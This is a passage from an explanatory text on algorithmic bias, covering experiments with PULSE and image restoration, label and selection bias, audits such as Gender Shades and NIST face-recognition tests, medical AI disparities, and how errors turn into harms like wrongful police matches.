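| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

Balanced training made all five methods fairer. DDRM went from the least fair to one of the fairest, while Posterior Sampling, already fairly even, barely changed. But the inequality between groups remained statistically significant for every method. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also tested PULSE on images of 4 by 4 pixels, averaged over many people, which contain almost no information about race. When trained on mostly white faces, PULSE produced almost only white faces. After balanced training it produced none, and the classifier labelled nearly all of its output "Southeast Asian" or "Latino Hispanic".

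The mostly white training set was also less than a quarter the size of the balanced one, so some of the improvement may come from having more photographs.

### Objectives that favour the majority

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explain why a program like PULSE might exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Suppose that 80% of the animals in a collection are dogs and 20% are cats, and that the pictures are very blurred. Even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a given cat as from a given dog. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this blur shows a dog is:

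(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program built to be right as often as possible will therefore always draw a dog. It will be right for 80% of the animals and wrong for every cat. As in the college admissions example, more data in the same proportions won't help.

To test this, Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, on a mix of 20% cats and 80% dogs. They then shrank pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs to 8 by 8 pixels and used PULSE to restore them. PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs but only 10 of the dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions in both the training and the test pictures, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and 1 of 500 cats into a dog. This reversal fits LeCun's prediction that PULSE would make everyone look African if its training data came from Senegal.

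The choice of method also affected the errors. Posterior Sampling picks at random among the animals that could have produced the blurred image, with more likely ones picked more often. With the network trained mostly on dogs, it got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong, so the numbers of errors were roughly equal even though the training data had not changed.

The error rates were still far apart, at 56% for cats and 12% for dogs. Developers could equalise them by giving both animals equal weight, but the program would then draw too many cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group is a majority and the blur can hide which group a picture belongs to, no method can both give every group the same error rate and produce each group in its true proportion. Someone has to choose between these two goals on grounds other than the data.

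In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticises the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. She argues that developers can't rely on better data alone, because real data are messy and nobody can anticipate every feature that will cause trouble. In her view, they should also consider how their design choices affect groups with few examples. One such choice is how long to train, since networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. Another is whether to use differential privacy, which limits each example's influence so that the model can reveal only so much about any individual in its data. This limit most affects people who have few others like them in the training set.

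Hooker had already run experiments on one design choice, pruning. Developers often prune a network to make it small enough for a phone, deleting the connections that seem to matter least. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) examined what networks lose when pruned. A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), compared full networks with versions that had lost 95% of their connections, averaging error rates over ten models. Pruning barely changed overall accuracy, but it raised errors disproportionately on images with under-represented features. Both versions had the same training data, so the data can't explain why errors increased, though they help explain which images were most affected.

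When the pandemic forced the cancellation of British final exams in 2020, officials used a model to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The model couldn't predict the top grade, A*, for a pupil at a school where no one had earned it before, however good the pupil's own record was. Grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor areas. Stinson argues that the fault lay in the model's design, which let a school's exam history constrain individual pupils' grades too tightly, and not in the training data, which included every school's history.

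### Labels that measure something else

A program can also predict its labels accurately and still fail a group if the labels don't mean the same thing for everyone. Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient was.

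Cost is a poor measure of illness when people have unequal access to care. One patient might see specialists regularly and cost $10,000 a year, while an equally ill patient struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicted both costs perfectly would give the second patient a lower score and a smaller chance of extra help.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. The choice of label caused this disparity. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

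More patient records would have improved the algorithm's cost predictions but would not have made cost a better measure of illness. A developer who tested those predictions against actual costs might have found nothing wrong. Splitting the error into noise, misfit and variance wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because that method also treats the recorded label as the truth. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with separate evidence of patients' health.

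### Selection into the data

Sometimes the labels are accurate but exist only for people someone selected. Police officers learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search him, and a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove that an algorithm trained on the results of prejudiced searches can be prejudiced in the opposite direction, contrary to the common saying "bias in, bias out".

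In the model, an officer estimates the probability that a pedestrian is carrying contraband and searches him if that probability is at least *c*, which represents the cost of a search. A prejudiced officer applies a lower threshold, *c* − τ, to Black pedestrians, and a larger τ means more prejudice. The officer also notices things that nobody records, such as nervous behaviour. The algorithm has only the recorded features and the results of the searches that took place.

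Suppose 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians look identical in the records. In each group, 20 behave suspiciously and half of those carry contraband, while 5% of the other 80 do. Each group therefore has 14 carriers. Officers search only the 20 suspicious white pedestrians and find contraband on 10. They search all 100 Black pedestrians and find it on 14. What an algorithm learns from these records depends on what the developer asks it to predict:

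| Prediction | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 50% | 14% |
| Whether officers will search the person | 20% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband, counting everyone unsearched as "no" | 10% | 14% |

If the algorithm predicts contraband from the searches alone, it rates white pedestrians as more than three times as risky, although the true rates are equal. This happens because the officers searched only white pedestrians who had behaved suspiciously but searched Black pedestrians regardless of behavior. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they prove that the more prejudiced the officers are, the lower the predicted risk for Black pedestrians becomes. If the developer chooses either of the other two predictions, the algorithm reproduces the officers' prejudice.

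The same reasoning applies to hiring. A manager who is prejudiced against Black applicants will hire only the ones who impress him most, often for qualities their files don't record. An algorithm trained on his employees' performance will overestimate other Black applicants with similar files. Black employees would be under-represented in its data, but its predictions would favour Black applicants. The proof is about the best predictor that unlimited data could produce, so collecting more records in the same way would not correct the estimates.

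Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm and left out selected searches to imitate different levels of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice increased, the algorithm placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of its risk ranking when it predicted contraband, but more when it predicted searches.

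The simulation assumes the same kind of prejudice as the theorem, so it can't show that real police data would produce a lenient algorithm. The result also depends on honest labels, and would fail if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored it on white ones. Other forms of discrimination, such as reliance on stereotypes, might have different effects.

### Adding one defect at a time

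Real datasets usually have several of these defects at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tried to separate them by deliberately damaging datasets. They used five datasets of records about people or communities and two of medical images, and made eight comparisons because one dataset served for two. In each comparison, they identified a historically disadvantaged group and measured the effects of the damage on an unaltered test set.

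To simulate under-representation, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To simulate biased labels, they kept all the data and changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. A positive label meant an outcome that would benefit the person, such as a good credit rating or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. They trained each model ten times. The table gives the average gap in false negative rates, in percentage points, for the main models in the study. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the gap with unaltered data.

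| Prediction and groups | Unaltered data | Group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women and men | 8 | 21* | 21* | 55* |
| High income, unmarried and married people | 36 | 29* | 43* | 63* |
| No reoffending, Black and white defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low violent crime, communities by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67* |
| Employment, other races and white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
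| Good credit, people up to 25 and over 25 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25* |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women and men | 1 | 6* | 9* | 48* |
| Skin tumours, dark and light skin | 9 | 11 | 16* | 28* |

Removing 80% of the group from the training data made no significant difference to the gap in any of the eight comparisons. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two and narrowed it in one. For the income predictions, the gap between women and men was 9 points with a fifth of the women left in the training data and 21 points with none. This fits the pattern Rolf and colleagues described, in which a group's first few examples help the most. Flipping just 20% of the positive labels widened the gap significantly in four comparisons.

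Biased labels generally did the most harm where the data contained strong proxies, or inputs that reveal group membership. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a second model to guess each person's group from the other inputs. Its AUC was 0.998, close to perfect, for sex in chest X-rays, but only 0.68 for race in the employment data. A model that can infer group membership can learn to give the mislabeled group fewer positive predictions. Without that information, the false labels tend to make the model miss more positive cases in both groups, so the gap changes less. In the income data, removing the inputs most closely linked to sex reduced the harm from biased labels.

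They also tested both defects together. With 20% of the positive labels flipped, leaving out the disadvantaged group's data gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The result is a reason to check labels before adding data, but it is weak evidence for leaving a group out.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation in training data. Their experiment supports this only in part, because it removed data from collections that were often unbalanced to begin with. People with dark skin made up 14% of the skin images. Removing those images raised the gap from 9 to 11 points, not a significant change, but the team did not test whether doubling or tripling them would have reduced it. Removing a fifth of a group's data is also hard to compare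 with falsifying a fifth of its positive labels, because the two have no common scale. The team treated the original labels as correct, although some may already have been biased.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups mainly for testing, because a developer can't detect a gap without it.

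### What survives of each side's position

LeCun's explanation of PULSE holds up fairly well. Balanced training improved fairness in every method that Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested, and Jalal and colleagues reversed the errors by swapping the proportions of cats and dogs. LeCun's broader claim, that data are the main source of bias in modern systems, depends on what counts as data. If data include what the labels mean and how people entered the records, the health-care algorithm had a data problem too. But his proposed remedy, equal numbers from each category, would not have fixed it, because a training set with equal numbers of Black and white patients would still have used cost as its label.

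Gebru was right that the make-up of a dataset can't account for all the harm. The experiments with restored images of cats and dogs and with pruned networks show that a design choice can change which groups bear the errors even when the data stay the same. They don't show how often such choices matter more than the data in systems that people use. They also can't test her larger point about society, but the health-care case supports it, because recognising that health-care costs understated Black patients' illness required knowing that those patients had less access to care.

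The developer of the skin classifier would need similar knowledge. If doctors had missed some cancers on dark skin and recorded them as benign, the training set would contain the same kind of false label that Ceccon and colleagues created on purpose. Adding thousands of photographs labelled the same way would teach the classifier to repeat the doctors' mistakes.

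## What tests of faces, skin images and X-rays have found

Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's classifier on different data, as researchers did with their own models in the experiments above, but they can audit it. An audit tests the finished system and reports its errors separately for each group. It can show that an error gap exists even when the developer keeps the training data secret. But without seeing that data, auditors usually can't show that a shortage of training data caused the gap.

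### How an audit works

The auditor first chooses which groups to compare, including combinations of groups. A face classifier could have tolerable average error rates for women and for people with dark skin, and still fail badly on women with dark skin.

The auditor then collects test cases whose correct answers are known, with enough cases from each group. If 5% of a clinic's patients have dark skin, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, while a balanced sample will include 500. The balanced sample gives a much better estimate of the classifier's error rate for the smaller group, though the overall error rate no longer describes the clinic's patients. The pictures should also be of similar quality across groups, or the auditor may mistake a difference between cameras for a difference between groups.

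The auditor should then apply the same threshold to everyone if the system will use a single threshold in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, follows this rule. A working system usually can't adjust to whoever is in the photo, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025. At one fixed threshold, a group can have more false positives than another but fewer false negatives, so the auditor should report both rates.

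### Why small groups are hard to audit

An error rate from a test set is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of cases. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

| Test cases in the group | Measured error rate | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 8.3 points |
| 500 | 10% | 2.6 points |
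| 5,000 | 10% | 0.8 points |

Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. The formula is rough for very small samples. With 5 errors in 50 cases, a more exact calculation gives a range of about 3% to 22%.

Suppose an auditor measures a 10% error rate on 50 images of dark skin and a 5% error rate on 5,000 images of light skin. The gap is 5 points, but its margin of error is about 8 points, so the true error rate for dark skin could be the same as for light skin, or even lower. Another 5,000 images of light skin would barely reduce that margin. The auditor would need about 860 images of dark skin to bring the margin on that group's error rate down to 2 points.

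For a false negative rate, *n* is the number of cancers. If one image in ten shows a cancer, the auditor would need about 8,600 images of dark skin to get the same margin. If the auditor compares many small groups, about one comparison in 20 will look statistically significant by chance, even if the system performs equally well on all of them.

### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The most influential audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ (a Chinese company's face-analysis service) that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru first found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one public test collection and 86.2% of another. They then built their own collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries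 they chose for skin tone and for the number of women in parliament.

They grouped people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types. "Lighter" meant types I to III on the Fitzpatrick scale and "darker" meant types IV to VI. The table gives the error rates from tests in April and May 2017.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
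|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The test set included about 270 darker women, so Microsoft's 20.8% error rate has a margin of only about 5 points. Combinations of groups also matter, because Face++ made almost no errors on men of either skin type, and an auditor who looked only at men would have found nothing wrong with it.

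These figures match the share of each group that the system misclassified, although Buolamwini and Gebru describe them as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct. The usual definition can't apply here, because in a group made up entirely of women, every answer of "female" is correct, so the positive predictive value is always 100%.

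Photo quality might have explained the unequal errors, because the African photographs tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, whose photographs were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. The South African set contained only about 27 lighter women, so zero errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. The comparison between darker women and the roughly 190 darker men is more reliable and also shows a large gap.

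The audit establishes an error gap but not its cause. None of the companies disclosed its training data, and lopsided public test collections are only indirect evidence about private training sets. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the whole explanation, because darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data.

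*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their systems within seven months. By August 2018, their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on darker women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Two companies that the first audit had not named did much worse on the same photographs. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker women, and Kairos's 22.5%.

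Public criticism probably prompted the improvement, although the comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. The re-audit used the same photographs as the first test, so they must have contained enough information to classify most of the darker women correctly. Noise therefore can't account for most of the original gap. But the companies could have changed their data, models or thresholds, and they could also have tuned the new versions to a test set they now knew about.

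### NIST's tests of face matching

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. In one-to-one matching, a system compares two photographs, such as a new picture of a traveller and the one in their passport. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database, called a gallery, for anyone who resembles the person in a new photograph. A false positive links photographs of two different people, while a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person.

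NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. With higher-quality photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people. Results varied widely between algorithms, and in one-to-many matching, those with the most even results across groups were also among the most accurate (NIST, 2019).

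The Security Industry Association objected in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that large ratios can exaggerate small risks. It noted that nearly all the comparisons between countries gave false match rates below 1%, and cited one algorithm that wrongly matched Black men in 0.025% of comparisons.

NIST's answer is that a search involves many comparisons. If each comparison between different people has a false match rate FMR, and the gallery contains N people, the chance of at least one false match is:

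1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the result is small, it is close to N × FMR. At an FMR of 0.025%, a search for a man who is not in a gallery of 10,000 similar men would produce at least one false match about 92% of the time. In practice, the operator would raise the threshold to prevent this, but would then miss more true matches.

A second example in NIST's slides shows how unequal rates combine with the make-up of the gallery. In it, the gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then has about an 18% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women are a minority of the gallery.

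These calculations treat a search as a series of separate comparisons. Some algorithms work differently and keep their false positive rate roughly constant as the gallery grows, so NIST also tests searches directly.

### Where face matching stands in 2026

Face recognition has become extremely accurate under good conditions. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 review, NIST's Patrick Grother writes that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed if the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph isn't too old and the new one is reasonably clear. He lists twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences as exceptions.

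According to a NIST summary from the end of 2025, leading algorithms generally still produce more false positives for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. Some developers have reduced these differences since 2019, and some algorithms show little variation. A 2025 test of the search software on the UK's Police National Database found gaps of the same kind.

Grother cites an algorithm the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. At a single threshold, it wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is more than 200 times the first.

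In its current test of one-to-many matching, NIST uses a gallery of about 350,000 people and divides them into eight groups by sex and region of birth. It uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which its records don't include. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the gallery return a false match, then applies that threshold to everyone.

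NIST highlights one result in which the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women, and another in which the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. Those ratios partly depend on how many women from each group are in the gallery, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The gallery contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. After adjusting for group size, the two ratios become roughly 60 and 50. The small number of West African women in the gallery had hidden most of the algorithm's difficulty in telling them apart. With another algorithm, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of East European women.

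NIST has become more confident about the cause of differences in false positives than its tests can justify. *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results for one-to-one matching, says that under-representation in the training data "can" produce these differences. The later slides state flatly that they occur because developers neither train algorithms on diverse data nor train them to equalise false positive rates. This explanation is plausible, and Grother supports it by reporting that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. But NIST tests submitted algorithms as black boxes, without examining their training data. Developers in China may also differ from those in Europe in other ways, such as the faces they use to choose a threshold.

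False negatives have different causes. NIST notes that they depend heavily on photo quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin or points at a tall person's chin can create a gap by itself. Changes in the face can also cause them. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, failed to find 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Teenagers' faces change quickly, so more training photographs might not remove that gap.

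Critics have complained that NIST's photographs are better than those from real surveillance cameras. NIST agrees, but says the gaps in false positives appear even with good photographs. Poor photographs may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm, and nobody has fully measured the effect.

Progress in other face-analysis tasks doesn't show that these gaps have closed. For example, Innovatrics recently reduced its errors in estimating the ages of East African men and women, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, but estimating someone's age doesn't require telling that person apart from anyone else.

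### Sony's consent-based benchmark

Many collections of faces contain photographs that researchers took from the internet without permission. In 2025, researchers at Sony AI released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so auditors don't have to guess these from appearance.

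The Sony team used the images to test existing models on tasks including finding faces, matching them, locating parts of the body and answering questions about pictures. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". FHIBE also records features such as hairstyle, which allowed the team to trace part of the gap to women's more varied hairstyles. When the researchers asked a neutral question about someone's occupation, a model sometimes gave a demeaning stereotype.

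The hairstyle finding goes further than most audit results by suggesting what a developer should fix. But it doesn't show that the training data lacked varied hairstyles, because a matching program might make errors when a person's hairstyle changes even after training on many such changes. FHIBE also averages only about 24 people per country, far too few to measure each country's error rate.

### Skin cancer on dark skin

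Medical audits are harder because confirming the correct answer may require a biopsy. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) presents a test set of 656 photographs of skin lesions from 570 patients at Stanford's clinics, all with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The researchers matched patients with the darkest skin, types V and VI, to patients with the lightest, types I and II, by diagnosis category, age, sex and date. This made it less likely that one group had harder cases.

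They tested three classifiers. DeepDerm missed 31% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 77% of those on the darkest. ModelDerm missed 59% and 88%. The third, trained on the HAM10000 collection, missed most cancers at every skin tone, so comparing only its false negative rates would have revealed little. But its AUC was 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest, which is not much better than guessing.

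The lightest group included only 49 cancers and the darkest only 48. DeepDerm's 46-point gap therefore has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the gap was almost certainly large, but its exact size is unclear. The test set also came from one institution and contained many uncommon conditions, on which all the classifiers performed poorly.

Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained two of the classifiers on some of the new images, and the gap between light and dark skin closed. This is much better evidence that the training data were at fault than anything in *Gender Shades* or NIST's tests. However, the new images differed from the old ones in more than skin tone, because they came from the same clinics as the test images and had more reliable diagnoses. To isolate the effect of skin tone, an experiment would also have to retrain the classifiers on equally good images of light skin and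 compare the results.

The reliability of the diagnoses matters because dermatologists also did worse on dark skin when they judged the photographs by eye. Developers often use such judgments to label training images.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern. They trained neural networks on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined. They measured how often the networks reported "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease, which is a false negative rate for disease in general. This error matters most where a hospital uses software to decide whose X-rays a doctor should read first.

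The networks missed disease more often in women, in patients under 20, in Black and Hispanic patients, and in patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

Unlike the auditors of commercial products, the researchers knew exactly which images the networks had been trained on. But they did not vary the mix of patients, so their results show an error gap without establishing its cause. A shortage of images of women is a weak explanation for the difference between the sexes, since women supplied more than 40% of the images in each collection. The experiments described earlier that did vary the share of women produced differing results on how much it mattered.

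In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker questioned whether the study had measured even the gap correctly. The labels in the collections came from software that scanned radiologists' reports, and both the reports and the software can be wrong. If labels are wrong more often for some groups, or if disease is more common in some groups, an auditor can find a gap that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

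### How wrong labels distort an audit

Suppose a perfect classifier is tested on 10,000 X-rays from one group, 100 of which show disease. The labelling software marks those 100 as diseased, but also wrongly marks 1% of the healthy X-rays, 99 in all. The classifier correctly calls those 99 healthy, but an auditor relying on these labels counts each as a missed case. The classifier's measured false negative rate is therefore 99 out of 199, or about 50%.

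In a second group of the same size, 1,000 X-rays show disease. The same 1% labelling error adds 90 false cases, so the measured false negative rate is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. The auditor would report a 41-point gap between the groups even though the classifier made no mistakes.

Wrong labels can also hide a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose 100 patients with dark skin have cancer, but doctors recorded 20 of the cancers as benign. A classifier that learned from similar records misses those 20 cancers and 10 others. An auditor who relies on the doctors' records sees 10 misses among 80 cancers, a rate of 12.5%, while the true rate is 30%. If the classifier misses 12% of cancers on light skin, where the records are accurate, the audit will find almost no difference between the groups. A larger test set with the same labelling errors would make the auditor more confident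 in this wrong result.

Random labeling errors distort test results more for small groups. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) left trained models unchanged and flipped up to 30% of the labels in their test sets. They then measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match what actually happens. In every dataset, the measured calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. When they flipped 10% of the labels in a task that predicted people's incomes, calibration error changed by at least 20%.

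Adebayo and colleagues used census, credit and text data and assumed that the original labels were correct. They also flipped labels at random, whereas doctors' mistakes may follow a pattern, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a medical audit. Laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, like those in the Stanford test set, avoid much of the problem of wrong labels, but they exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to biopsy.

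### General-purpose models in medicine

Newer medical models often learn from large collections of images and text without a separate label for each disease. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on chest X-rays and their reports. These included CheXzero, which can look for a disease a user describes in words. The models missed disease more often in marginalised groups than radiologists did, and Black women were among the worst affected.

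The comparison with radiologists makes it less likely that these patients' X-rays were harder to read, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused the problem. The team also found that the models' internal representations contained a lot of information about patients' demographics. A model could use this information as a shortcut, but the finding doesn't prove that these models did.

Auditors can test language models by changing only the description of a patient, which is impossible with photographs. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions. One version omitted the patient's background, and the others added details such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about how urgently to treat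 the patient, which tests to order and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

The added details changed the advice. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients. They recommended mental-health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

Because the symptoms were identical in every version, differences in illness or record quality can't explain these results. The answers changed because the description changed, which an ordinary comparison between groups of real patients can't establish. The results don't show whether the models were trained on too few examples of some patients or on plenty of text that repeated a stereotype about them. Adding more of that stereotyped text could make the advice worse.

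## How an error becomes a harm

The error rates in an audit show how often a system is wrong, but not how its mistakes harm people. When an algorithm confuses two strangers in one of NIST's tests, neither is harmed, but if the police act on the same mistake, one of them may go to jail.

### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = people exposed × error rate × cost of each error

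The people exposed to an error are those it could happen to, so only people with cancer are exposed to a missed diagnosis, and only people without it to a needless biopsy. The total harm is therefore the harm from false negatives plus the harm from false positives, each estimated separately.

The table applies the formula to the bird app and the skin classifier. The error rates are the ones given at the start, and the other figures are invented. The table assumes that correcting a bird's name takes a minute and that one missed cancer in ten leads to a death that earlier treatment would have prevented.

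| | Exposed per year | Error rate | Errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler photographs | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 67 hours of users' time |
| Cancers on dark skin | 200 | 40% | 80 | 8 deaths |
| Cancers on light skin | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 25 deaths |

The bird app makes 50 times as many errors on warblers as the skin classifier makes on dark skin, but does far less harm. The table also shows that the group with the higher error rate does not always suffer the most total harm. More light-skinned patients die from missed diagnoses, because many more of them have skin cancer. But a dark-skinned patient with cancer has a 4% chance of dying because of a missed diagnosis, compared with 0.5% for a light-skinned patient. A hospital trying to prevent as many deaths as possible might improve accuracy on light skin first, while one concerned about the patients at greatest risk would start with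 dark skin.

The harm an error does depends on what happens next. If a dermatologist examines every patient anyway, she will catch some of the cancers that the classifier misses. Someone who uses the classifier at home may cancel an appointment because of a false "benign" result.

### Equal error rates, unequal exposure

Two groups can have the same error rate and still suffer very different amounts of harm. Suppose a face-scanning system has a false positive rate of 1% for both groups, and nobody it scans is on the watch list. In a year, the police scan one group 40,000 times per 100,000 residents and the other 10,000 times per 100,000. The first group has 400 false matches per 100,000 residents and the second has 100. An audit that compared only error rates would find no gap. If only the first group's false positive rate rose to 2%, it would have 800 false matches per 100,000 residents,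 eight times as many as the second.

Police in South Wales can photograph someone with a smartphone and compare the face with custody photographs and other databases. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those the officers chose to scan but only about 7% of the local population. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained these figures from the force, and the Guardian published them, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Per resident, officers scanned people from ethnic minorities about four times as often as white people. Relative to each group's share of arrests, the ratio falls to about two and a half. But arrests are an imperfect basis for comparison, because the same habits of suspicion may influence whom officers arrest and whom they scan.

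Officers scanned only 257 adults and 14 children in the whole year, about 65 of them from ethnic minorities. At a false positive rate of 1%, the scans would have produced about three false matches, probably none or one of them in the minority group. The force did not publish how many matches were wrong. It reported that a third of matches led to no further action, but that can also happen after a correct match. Some scans may have helped the person scanned, since about one in ten involved a suspected missing person.

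South Wales Police acknowledged concerns about disproportionality and said it was reviewing its approach. Big Brother Watch says data from an earlier trial showed a similar pattern. Better software would not change that pattern, because officers decide whom to scan.

### Lost opportunities and demeaning labels

In the harms described so far, people lose something, such as time, health or freedom. When a system distributes resources or opportunities unequally, researchers call the result allocative harm. A system can also demean people without taking anything from them, which researchers call representational harm.

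In 2015, Google Photos, an app that sorts users' pictures by what they show, labelled two Black people as "gorillas". One of them, the software developer Jacky Alciné, made the result public, and Google apologised. Its developers said the training data had contained too few Black faces. Racists have long compared Black people to apes, so the label insulted many people who had never used the app, though neither of the two people labelled lost a job or a loan. An ordinary error count doesn't measure this insult, because labelling a person "gorilla" or "tree" counts as one mistake either way.

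Google responded by preventing the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported in 2023 that the block was still in place. The block raised the app's false negative rate for gorillas to 100%, which made the app less accurate but also less harmful. It did not improve how the app recognised Black people.

### From a false match to an arrest

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Almost ten months later, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never visited the town. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which sets out the allegations in his lawsuit, gives the most detailed account.

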